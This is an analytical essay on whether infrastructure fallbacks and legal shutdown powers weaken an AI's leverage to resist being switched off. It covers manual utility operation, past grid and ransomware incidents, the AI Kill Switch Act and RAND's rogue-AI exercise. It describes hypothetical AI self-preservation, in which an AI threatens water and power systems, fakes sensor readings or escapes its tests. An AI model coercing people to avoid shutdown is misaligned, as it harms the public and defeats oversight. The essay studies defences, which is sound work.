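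Staffing is harder to fix. One position covered around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The software company BlackBerry published a composite account of a water utility under attack in which only three people are qualified to take the readings. Each would have to work 56 hours a week, which they might manage for a few weeks but probably not for three months. The manager's scheduling app runs on the network that staff have just disconnected, and the printed call list is 14 months out of date.

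Regulations can also limit how long operators can run a plant by hand. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a utility that uses surface water can test samples by hand every four hours if its continuous chlorine monitor fails, but only for five working days. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer can use hand samples indefinitely. A larger utility planning for three months of isolation therefore needs monitors that work without outside connections, or an agreement with its regulator.

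Some equipment is too spread out to operate manually. Suppose a utility has 60 pumping stations that each need a half-hour visit, including the drive, every four hours. That is 30 hours of work every four hours, so seven or eight people have to be on duty at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, the utility would need about 32 staff for these visits alone.

Other processes are too fast for people to control by hand. Breakers on a high-voltage line have to clear a short circuit in around a tenth of a second, and a turbine that suddenly loses its load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds. The fallback for these has to be a simple automatic device that an AI can't reprogram, such as a fuse, a pressure-relief valve or a mechanical overspeed trip.

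### Why identical backups fail together

A spare helps only if it still works when the original fails. Suppose each of two controllers has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a flood or a software bug, the chance rises to

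$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

or about 1 in 925. Adding a third identical controller would barely help, because the shared causes alone account for 1 in 1,000.

Identical spares give even less protection against an intelligent attacker. An AI that has found a flaw in one controller can use it on every copy, so the copies share nearly all of the risk. Attacks on water systems in Minnesota in July 2026 showed how a shared weakness can expose separate towns. The mayor of Braham, one of the towns, told The Bond Buyer that the hackers had used two internet ports common to many systems, and "anyone who was on those ports got hit".

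A backup that works differently from the main system can avoid sharing its flaws. A float switch, for example, has no software, so a software flaw in the main controller doesn't affect it. But controllers from two manufacturers may still fail together if both contain the same software library or depend on the same login server.

Using two different control systems has drawbacks too. Staff have to learn both and stock parts for both. If either controller could open a dam's floodgates, an attacker would have two ways to cause a flood. The backup should therefore be able to keep the service running without being able to do much damage.

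US disinfection rules, as reproduced by the compliance company J. J. Keller, already require certain water systems to have either backup disinfection equipment with its own power supply or a device that automatically stops the water when chlorine falls too low. The automatic stop protects people from untreated water, but an AI that could fake a low chlorine reading could use it to cut off the supply. Backup equipment would be the better choice against that threat.

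Stored water is a useful backup because it gives staff time to react. Connecticut's *Potable Water Storage Facilities* standard sets a minimum of about one day's average use for systems that don't provide water for firefighting, though those with ample production and standby power may store less.

### A water utility's first three days

Imagine a town of 10,000 people that treats river water and uses a million gallons a day at a steady rate. Its tower holds a million gallons, and its pumps can supply 1.5 million a day. At 4 p.m. on Monday, with 750,000 gallons in the tower, an AI takes over the control network and stops every pump. The screens still show normal operation. The town uses about 42,000 gallons an hour, so the tower will be empty in 18 hours.

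The table compares two versions of the town. The numbers are invented, but many of the details come from the utilities and rules described above.

| Hours after the attack | Prepared | Unprepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | The tower drops below 700,000 gallons and sets off a float alarm that doesn't use the control network. An operator arrives and finds that the gauge disagrees with the screen. | Nobody notices. |
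| 2–4 | Staff disconnect the control network from outside, switch the pumps to "hand" and set the chlorine dose from a printed sheet. Pumping resumes with 583,000 gallons left. | Nobody notices. |
| 4–18 | The tower refills. Staff test the chlorine every four hours. | At hour 16, people on high ground report low pressure. Staff try the hand switches, which run through the disabled controller and do nothing. The tower empties at hour 18. |
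| 18–36 | The tower is full at hour 24, and staff slow the pumps to match demand. Technicians copy the affected disks for investigators and begin rebuilding from offline backups. | The town has no water for 12 hours. At hour 30, an electrician wires the pumps around the controller. Pressure is back to normal by hour 36. |
| 36–72 | Technicians test the rebuilt controllers on one pump at a time. The rest stay on manual control. | Staff flush the pipes and send samples to a laboratory. People still have to boil their water at hour 72. |

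The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Incident Action Checklist* (2024) advises utilities to disconnect compromised computers without turning them off or rebooting them, to preserve evidence. It also recommends training staff in manual operation and holding drills.

An unprepared town can learn about a failure from its customers. Newstalk 870's *Ephrata Still Facing Water Boil Advisory Due to Backflow* reports that the monitoring and alarms failed in Ephrata, Washington, and officials found out when people called about low pressure.

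The harm continues after the pumps restart, because low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes. The EPA defines pressure loss as pressure below 20 pounds per square inch. *Boil Water Advisory*, from Washington's utility DC Water, says that an advisory lasts until two rounds of tests show that the water is safe. If each round takes a day and the first begins at hour 36, people in the unprepared town will be boiling water until hour 84.

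An AI could therefore credibly threaten the unprepared town with 12 hours without water, followed by another 54 hours in which residents would have to boil it. The same attack on the prepared town would require overtime and some repairs, but no customer would lose water. The difference comes from an independent alarm, properly wired switches, printed settings, offline backups and practice.

This assumes the AI only stopped the pumps. If it had damaged them, for example by running them against closed valves until they overheated, the hand switches would be useless and the town would need spare pumps. The staff might also struggle to continue for more than a few days. Utilities usually plan to borrow workers from their neighbours, but an AI could attack the neighbours at the same time. The July guidance warns that operators would also compete for contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

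### Costs and adoption in late 2026

There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of the cost of bringing utilities up to the CI Fortify standard, or a count of how many have reached it. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would need to spend money and might have to redesign their systems. According to POWER, electricity companies that run their controls through the cloud or let vendors manage their protective relays probably have a large gap to close to meet the standard.

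Small towns have the hardest time paying for manual operation. Braham has about 1,700 residents and two public works employees. After a cyberattack in July, they disconnected the water plant from the internet and ran it by hand, which meant going to the plant for every adjustment. The mayor said in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget, because state aid had stayed flat while costs rose. Another operator at $100,000 a year would cost about $59 per resident in Braham, compared with 59 cents in a city a hundred times larger.

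CISA can offer less help than it did. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it has lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025 and is ending six kinds of free assessment, including one that examined whether an organisation could keep operating in a crisis. CISA says its published performance goals serve the same purposes. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said it wasn't clear who else could provide such assessments at a price these operators could afford. CISA has permission to hire 329 people and gives its regional teams high priority.

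CISA is still assessing whether some operators can isolate and recover their systems. In September 2026, it was preparing further guidance based on the results, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at the agency, warned that small, separate tests can give false confidence, and that operators won't know whether a plan works until they try it on the whole system.

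The Australian agency isn't a regulator, so operators don't have to follow its advice. Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to make any of it mandatory. In the United States, water systems serving at least 3,300 people must certify that they have an emergency response plan. Morley (2025) gives December 30, 2026 as the deadline for those serving fewer than 50,000. Braham is below the 3,300-person threshold. Certifying a plan is also much easier than showing that a plant can run alone for three months.

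## How much harm fallbacks have removed in past attacks, blackouts and extortion

The prepared town is fictional, but real operators have closed breakers by hand, reloaded controllers from backups and refused to pay extortionists. Sabotage without a demand is evidence only of whether fallbacks reduce harm. To learn whether they also weaken a coercer, we need cases in which the attacker demanded something. Most of those involve ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

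### Sabotage in Ukraine and Poland

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors and switched off substations. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers had studied the network for about six months, and the attack cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*.

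As a fallback, the distributors sent crews to the substations to switch them from automatic to manual and close the breakers by hand, while the control system was still infected. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that all service was back within three to six hours. The attackers had tried to hinder the recovery by disabling backup power for the distributors' telephone system, which made it harder for staff to communicate, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory.

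If every customer had been without power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. If they had instead had to wait a week for the distributors to get their control systems working, it would have been 37.8 million, so closing the breakers by hand would have removed about 96 percent of the harm. The week is a guess and may be too short, since operators were still working under constraints long after the power came back.

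This was possible because the attackers mainly destroyed the converters that connected older equipment to the network and did little damage to the grid itself, so crews could still close the breakers. The distributors also still had enough people who could run substations without computers. SANS warned at the time that more automated utilities might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

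Attackers hit Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers destroyed controllers that connected the farms to grid operators. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating because they didn't need outside instructions. Even losing all of these farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program designed to wipe the computers.

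The attackers came closer to cutting off service at a smaller heating and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they stopped several controllers at around 7 a.m. and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and water treatment shut down. About half an hour later, operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The plant had only a short outage, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

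The operators were also lucky. They thought a contractor had made a mistake, while the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 a.m. An attacker who was watching the recovery could have stopped the controllers again. Resetting the controllers also erased the logs, which is one reason investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. The EPA's advice to preserve evidence can therefore conflict with the need to get a plant running.

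The attackers had also prepared for a recovery. They reset ten network devices, changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable addresses. They had got in through a controller with a mobile modem and a default password, which the plant probably didn't think of as a connection to the outside. The modem was on a private mobile network run by the grid operator, and the attackers had entered that network from a wind farm. Operators are supposed to find links like this when they map their connections under the CI Fortify guidance.

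### Restarting the Iberian grid

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of technical problems, including poor voltage control, that caused generators to disconnect one after another.

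Operators re-energised a line from France to Spain 11 minutes after the collapse and Spain's link to Morocco after half an hour, PAC World reports. Portugal had no such help at first and had to try a black start, in which power plants restart without power from the grid. Within about ten minutes of the collapse, it asked two plants to do this, but both failed at first. They succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025), and a line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36.

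Portugal took just under 12 hours to restore its transmission grid, and Spain took about 15 and a half. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7 the next morning.

The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* attributes at least seven deaths in Spain to this short outage. Three of the dead were members of one family, who are thought to have died of carbon monoxide poisoning from their fallback, a faulty generator at home.

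The investigators' final report found that other black-start units had also failed and that some companies had trouble communicating, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. A plant that is supposed to be able to start itself may fail to do so in a real blackout, and Portugal lost more than three hours to such a failure. The report called for compulsory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to certain equipment, according to Digital Substation.

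This was still close to a best case for a whole-grid collapse, because the neighbouring grids were working, nobody was interfering with the restart, and engineers could trust their instruments. Someone able to cause a similar blackout could credibly threaten most of a day without power, but could threaten a much longer outage only if they could also obstruct the recovery.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called RADICS that aimed to restore power within a week of a cyberattack too severe for utilities' ordinary recovery plans. In November 2018, DARPA brought engineers to Plum Island, off Long Island, to practise black-starting a small, isolated grid while a team of hackers attacked it. In the scenario, the power had already been out for weeks. The programme developed emergency communications that didn't depend on the utilities' own networks, and ways to detect false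 instrument readings.

The target of a week is about nine times as long as Red Eléctrica needed to restore nearly all demand, which gives a rough idea of how much time DARPA's planners thought an active attacker could add. But it is only a target, and a drill on a small grid, with attacks chosen by the organisers, can't show how long a real country would take to restore power.

### Norsk Hydro's refusal

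Ransomware attackers have usually done their damage before they demand a ransom. Their leverage is therefore the part of the victim's loss that paying would avoid, which can be much smaller than the total loss.

Employees at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with a staff of 35,000, found their computers locked by ransomware on 19 March 2019. The attack began with an infected email that an employee had opened three months earlier, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Executives decided on the first day not to pay the ransom. The company restored data from backup servers while staff worked with pen and paper. Some plants switched to manual procedures, and retired employees who remembered the old paper system returned to help.

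How well this worked depended on the type of plant. Energy, bauxite and alumina operations ran as normal, and primary metal did so with more manual work. The extruded aluminium products unit was at about half its normal capacity two days after the attack, according to a Hydro notice. After nine days, most of that unit was at 80 to 85 percent, but the part that makes building systems was at 40 to 50 percent, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). Claims Journal (2019) reported that by 5 April output at most operations was normal or close to it, while billing and reporting were still delayed.

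Hydro puts the total cost of the attack at around 800 million kroner, or about $90 million at the time. Briggs gives $71 million, close to the bottom of an earlier company estimate of 650 to 750 million kroner. By any of these estimates, the attack was expensive even though Hydro had working fallbacks.

But Norsk Hydro would have lost most of that money even if it had paid the ransom. Torstein Gimnes Are, its information security officer, pointed out that a key might unlock the files, but the company would still have to rebuild its servers, PCs and networks to be sure the attackers were gone. That part of the loss therefore gave the attackers no leverage.

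### Colonial Pipeline's payment

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, also had good backups but still paid a ransom. It discovered the attack on the morning of 7 May 2021 and shut the pipeline down. It decided to negotiate that evening and paid $4.4 million the next day. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, explained why at a Senate hearing, transcribed in the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

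Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said the company had "really good backups", but it took days to go through them. When Colonial decided to pay the ransom, nobody knew whether the backups were usable. If the attackers had corrupted them, Colonial would have had to rebuild the system, and the pipeline might have been shut for a week, according to Government Technology.

The backups turned out to be usable. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm that handled the recovery, testified that the attackers' unlocking tool worked but restoring from backups was quicker, according to SC Media's *I did not like handing that money over to criminals*. Blount was more positive about the tool, telling senators that the company had used the keys and benefited from them.

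Paying may still have been a reasonable bet. Suppose Blount had thought there was a 5 percent chance that the backups were bad, and that the tool would prevent the resulting delay. The ransom would be worth paying if the delay would cost more than $88 million, or 88 cents for each of the about 100 million gallons the pipeline carries in a day. A company that had recently tested a full restoration from backups it knew the attackers couldn't reach would have put the chance of failure much lower.

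Colonial also did not know whether the attackers had reached the computers that run the pipeline, so it shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Blount said that even a 1 percent chance that they had would have justified this. By the time of the hearing a month later, investigators had found no sign that the attackers ever reached those computers. The pipeline stayed down from Friday until the following Wednesday afternoon, and one senator said that nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. If Colonial had been able to show quickly that the attackers could not reach the computers, it might have kept the fuel moving.

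Manual operation helped only a little. Colonial ran small portions of the pipeline by hand to ease the shortages, but its operations team thought fixing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Blount said many of the people who knew how to run it manually had retired or were about to.

### Backups and ransom payments

Two cases can't show whether backups generally reduce ransom payments. In 2024 the security company Sophos published a larger comparison, based on a survey of 2,974 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94 percent of cases and succeeded in 57 percent of those attempts, so just over half of the victims had their backups compromised.

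| Sophos survey, 2024 | Attackers compromised the backups | Backups survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that paid to recover data | 67% | 36% |
| Median demand | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Median payment | $2 million | $1.06 million |
| Median recovery cost | $3 million | $375,000 |

Victims whose backups survived paid about half as often, and their payments were about half as large. More than a third of these victims still paid. Some may have been unsure, as Colonial was, whether their backups would work, or may have expected a full restoration to take too long.

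The comparison probably exaggerates how much backups help. An organisation that protects its backups is likely to be good at other defences too, such as detecting intruders early and keeping them away from important systems. Attackers who reach the backups have usually got further into the network, so they may also have locked more files and learned more about what the victim can afford. Either would raise payments and recovery costs even if the backups made no difference. Sophos also sells ransomware protection, and the answers rely on victims' recollections.

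The attackers' behaviour is better evidence that backups matter. They looked for backups in 94 percent of cases, even though searching takes time and makes them more likely to be noticed. They presumably do this because victims who can restore their own files are harder to extort.

The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen. Among clients of Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware groups on behalf of victims, it fell from 85 percent in the first quarter of 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025, though these clients may not be typical. Sophos's 2025 survey found a higher rate, about half, but only among organisations whose data had been encrypted, while Coveware's figure also includes cases in which the attackers only stole data.

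Sophos's surveys don't fit very well with the idea that backups caused the decline in ransom payments. In 2025, 54 percent of victims with encrypted data used backups to restore it, the lowest share in six years. Over the same period, governments put some ransomware groups under sanctions, which can make paying them illegal, and police disrupted others. Victims also had more reasons to doubt that criminals would keep their promises. Backups probably account for part of the decline, but these figures can't show how much.

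### From locking data to leaking it

In November 2019, a group called Maze stole files from Allied Universal, an American security company, before locking its computers. When the company didn't pay in time, Maze published some of the files. Other groups quickly copied the method. By the last quarter of 2020, 70 percent of the cases Coveware handled involved a threat to publish stolen data. The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline took nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours before they locked anything.

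Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen files, because they can replace lost files but can't make published ones secret again. In the earlier formula for $qK$, backups reduce harm by shortening $T$, the time people go without a service, and a leak doesn't interrupt a service. A company can reduce the harm from a leak only through other preparations, such as deleting data it doesn't need or encrypting what it keeps so that thieves can't read it.

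Better backups are a plausible reason for the switch to stealing data, and the timing is about right. But criminals had a reason to steal data even from victims without backups, since a second threat adds pressure. Nobody has separated the two motives. Either way, extortionists facing a defence against one kind of harm were able to add another within about a year, using access they already had.

Threatening to leak stolen data seems to be less effective than locking files. In the third quarter of 2025, 19 percent of Coveware's clients who faced only data theft paid, compared with 23 percent of all its clients. Schelling's condition that giving in must prevent the harm helps explain why. A victim can ask the criminals to unlock a few files as a test before paying, but can't check whether they have deleted every copy of the stolen data.

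Victims have good reason to doubt that criminals will delete stolen data after being paid. When British police and their partners took over the LockBit group's systems in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid. The same year, the American payments company Change Healthcare paid $22 million, and a second group then threatened to publish its data. Each broken promise makes the next victim less likely to pay, so the criminals have collectively weakened their own threat.

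### Differences between criminals and an AI

Ransomware groups want money and can settle for whatever a victim is willing to pay. The victim can compare the ransom with the cost of refusing, and the criminals usually move on once they are paid. A single payment can't satisfy an AI that wants to stay on, because people would have to keep complying for as long as it ran. They would also be giving up something much harder to value than a $4.4 million ransom.

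Criminals mostly attack one victim at a time, so others are free to help. Microsoft sent specialists to Norsk Hydro's offices in Norway and a plant in Hungary, and Colonial brought in three security firms. After its blackout, Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. An AI that attacked many companies or countries at once could leave each of them without this help, and recovery would then take far longer than it did in these isolated incidents.

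An AI facing shutdown may also have less reason to hold back than a ransomware group. The group gains little by destroying a victim that might still pay, and if the victim recovers without paying, the group can try another. The AI may have no later victim, so it might do damage that the attackers in these cases avoided, such as wrecking the breakers that Ukrainian crews closed by hand.

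## Whether anyone would give the shutdown order

Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline as a precaution, before it knew whether the attackers could reach the controls. People facing a dangerous AI might be less decisive. An off switch removes an AI's leverage only if somebody would use it, and that depends on who has the authority to order a shutdown, how fast they can decide, and what they would lose by ordering it.

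A company can switch off its own model at any time, but it may lose more by shutting down a dangerous model than by leaving it on, as the leverage calculation showed. Governments have a stronger reason to act, but so far their authority to do so is less clear.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, to write detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

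The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not apply to a start-up with a very capable model and few customers, or to a laboratory that never offered its model to anyone, although the Secretary could change the definitions.

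Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users or particular ones, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it fewer chips or disabling one of its abilities. Moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version would do more than anything else in the bill to make a shutdown less disruptive, but the Secretary would only have to consider requiring it. The Secretary would likewise only have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

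The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
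- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

An AI that threatened a water utility to stay on would probably meet the last description before it did any damage, so the Secretary could act before anyone died.

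*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach of Hugging Face, but Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models got out. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill than during an emergency.

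The reporting deadline is also long. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI noticed the July breakout on day 11, so its deadline would have fallen on day 26, nearly two weeks after it disclosed the breach.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, tell its users, and preserve the model's weights and activity records. Officials would then check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary hadn't answered after five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken order easier to reverse, which should make officials more willing to give one, but it also leaves a copy that somebody could steal or restart.

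The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, which comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model could pay the fine and still make money, at least until the government took it to court.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. House Democrats have just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which may help the bill if it has to wait for the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in kill switches but predicts that divided government will make the timing of any law uncertain.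 House Republicans have also proposed a narrower bill to help federal agencies shut off AI agents on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Thierer thinks the government very probably couldn't use such a power immediately in a real incident, and is more likely to misuse it. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing on safety. The point about speed seems right for an AI that is spreading quickly, but it is weaker for coercion, because an AI that makes a demand has to give people time to meet it.

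### The British proposal on data centres

In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to a cyber security bill, with 11 other MPs as sponsors. It would let a minister order a data centre, or AI systems in it, to be shut down if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped compromise important computer systems in a way that posed a catastrophic risk.

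Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide a secure channel for the minister, and hold regular drills. The American bill requires neither the channel nor the drills. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, so the power would not depend entirely on the operator's cooperation. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

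A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* raises two practical objections to shutting down a data centre. Large online services often move to another region automatically when one data centre fails, so the AI might carry on elsewhere, possibly abroad. The shutdown would also disrupt everyone else using the building, including banks and trading firms. Officials could avoid much of this disruption by stopping only the dangerous program, but they would need to know in advance which machines it ran on and what else depended on it.

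The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). It evidently didn't get into the bill, because members of the House of Lords were still calling for an AI kill switch in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The other half is British companies' reliance on foreign technology. A British minister can't order a foreign data centre to close, and British firms that depend on foreign models can't control when others switch those models off. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy on this reliance (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

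The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from the same week that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could help a minister decide when a shutdown was necessary, but a separate step would be needed to carry it out.

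### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has already caused a company to take leading models offline by using a law meant for another purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under export-control law. It barred every foreign national, even inside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 12:25 a.m. the next day, Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic therefore took at most about seven hours to comply.

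The government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which could give users access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the underlying model. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and said that people could get similar results from other companies' models. It objected to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". However, it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

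The shutdown went further than the directive required because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A company that can't block only the users an order covers must either defy the order or switch the model off for everyone. Lieu uses the case to argue for milder options, complaining that Washington had no choice between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

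Users could switch to Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, or to a competitor's. That would have kept the disruption small for most of them, although nobody seems to have measured it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic brought the models back.

This is good evidence that a cooperating company can withdraw a widely used model in an evening, but weak evidence about an AI that wants to stay on. The officials were worried about what people might do with the models, and there is no sign that the models resisted or threatened anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for all customers, which would not by itself have stopped copies running inside the company.

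The harm also fell mainly on Anthropic and its customers rather than on the officials who sent the letter. Relations between the company and the administration were already bad, and some observers saw the directive as punishment. Officials might hesitate much longer over an order that would leave voters without water.

### RAND's exercise and the problem of attribution

In June, officials knew which models worried them and who ran them. Participants in RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents started without that knowledge. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with a total of 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response to a two-stage crisis.

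In the first stage of the scenario, an unknown attacker had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and equipment in water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles. In the second stage, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

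The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants wanted much faster ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, which would let leaders begin a partial shutdown before they knew who the attacker was.

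The script put a week between the two stages, which turned out to be realistic, since investigators took at least that long to connect the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI. A delay like that could be very harmful if an AI used it to spread. In case one of the leverage calculation, if each day of waiting lowered the chance of a successful shutdown by five percentage points, the AI's leverage would rise from 80 to about 126 after a week, which is more than people would lose by leaving it uncontrolled permanently.

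Attribution should be easier when an AI is coercing people, because it has to tell them that it is behind the threat. But a criminal or a foreign government could pose as a rogue AI, and officials might still want proof before they cut off a major company's data centres.

In every run, participants also questioned whether the government could switch off robots and infrastructure controls on a large scale if the president ordered it, and they didn't know which systems to unplug first. They wanted backups for critical infrastructure and estimates of the side effects of emergency measures. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate a response. Even if a law like the AI Kill Switch Act gave officials authority over AI companies, officials would still need to know which pumps and substations to disconnect.

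The exercise is weaker evidence of whether leaders would go through with a shutdown. The participants were advising an imaginary president and would lose nothing if they were wrong. The AI also made no demands, so nobody had to weigh a threat against an offer to leave people alone.

### Disconnecting many data centres at once

Officials would need to estimate the side effects of a shutdown, including its effect on the electricity grid. When a lot of demand disappears at once, generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and the frequency rises. Voltage tends to rise too, because the lines are carrying less. If either goes too high, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the surplus can turn into a shortage. Gruetzemacher points out that automatic disconnections already occur under the standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability regulator, when the frequency strays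 too far from normal.

In a made-up example, a 60-hertz grid has 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines, and its data centres use 6,000 megawatts. If all the data centres stopped in the same second, the frequency would start rising at $60 \times 6{,}000 / 400{,}000 = 0.9$ hertz per second, and would pass 61 hertz in just over a second unless something slowed it. If operators instead disconnected 100 megawatts every 30 seconds, the shutdown would take half an hour, and each step would start a rise of only 0.015 hertz per second, which generators could easily correct.

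Half an hour is a long time to give an AI that knows it is being shut down, so staff could first cut the data centres' outside network links, which barely changes their electricity use, and then remove the power in stages.

An order to stop a popular model everywhere at once could disturb the grid even if nobody cut the power, because chips use much less power when they are idle. If the order were badly planned, data centres might also switch to their own generators, as under the Texas rules for large customers, which would disturb the grid just as much and leave the AI running.

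An AI that controlled enough chips could also threaten to start and stop them all together, which would endanger the power grid even if the AI hadn't hacked any utilities. Equipment that limits how quickly a data centre's power demand can change would weaken that threat and make an emergency shutdown safer, if the AI couldn't reprogram the equipment.

### Whether resilience makes the order credible

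Drastic containment, such as shutting down networks or electricity over a wide area, would do severe damage. Gruetzemacher thinks this may make leaders unlikely to order it, and that an AI could count on their reluctance. He proposes preparing for the damage by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. Leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to give the order, and an AI that knew this would have less reason to try to take control.

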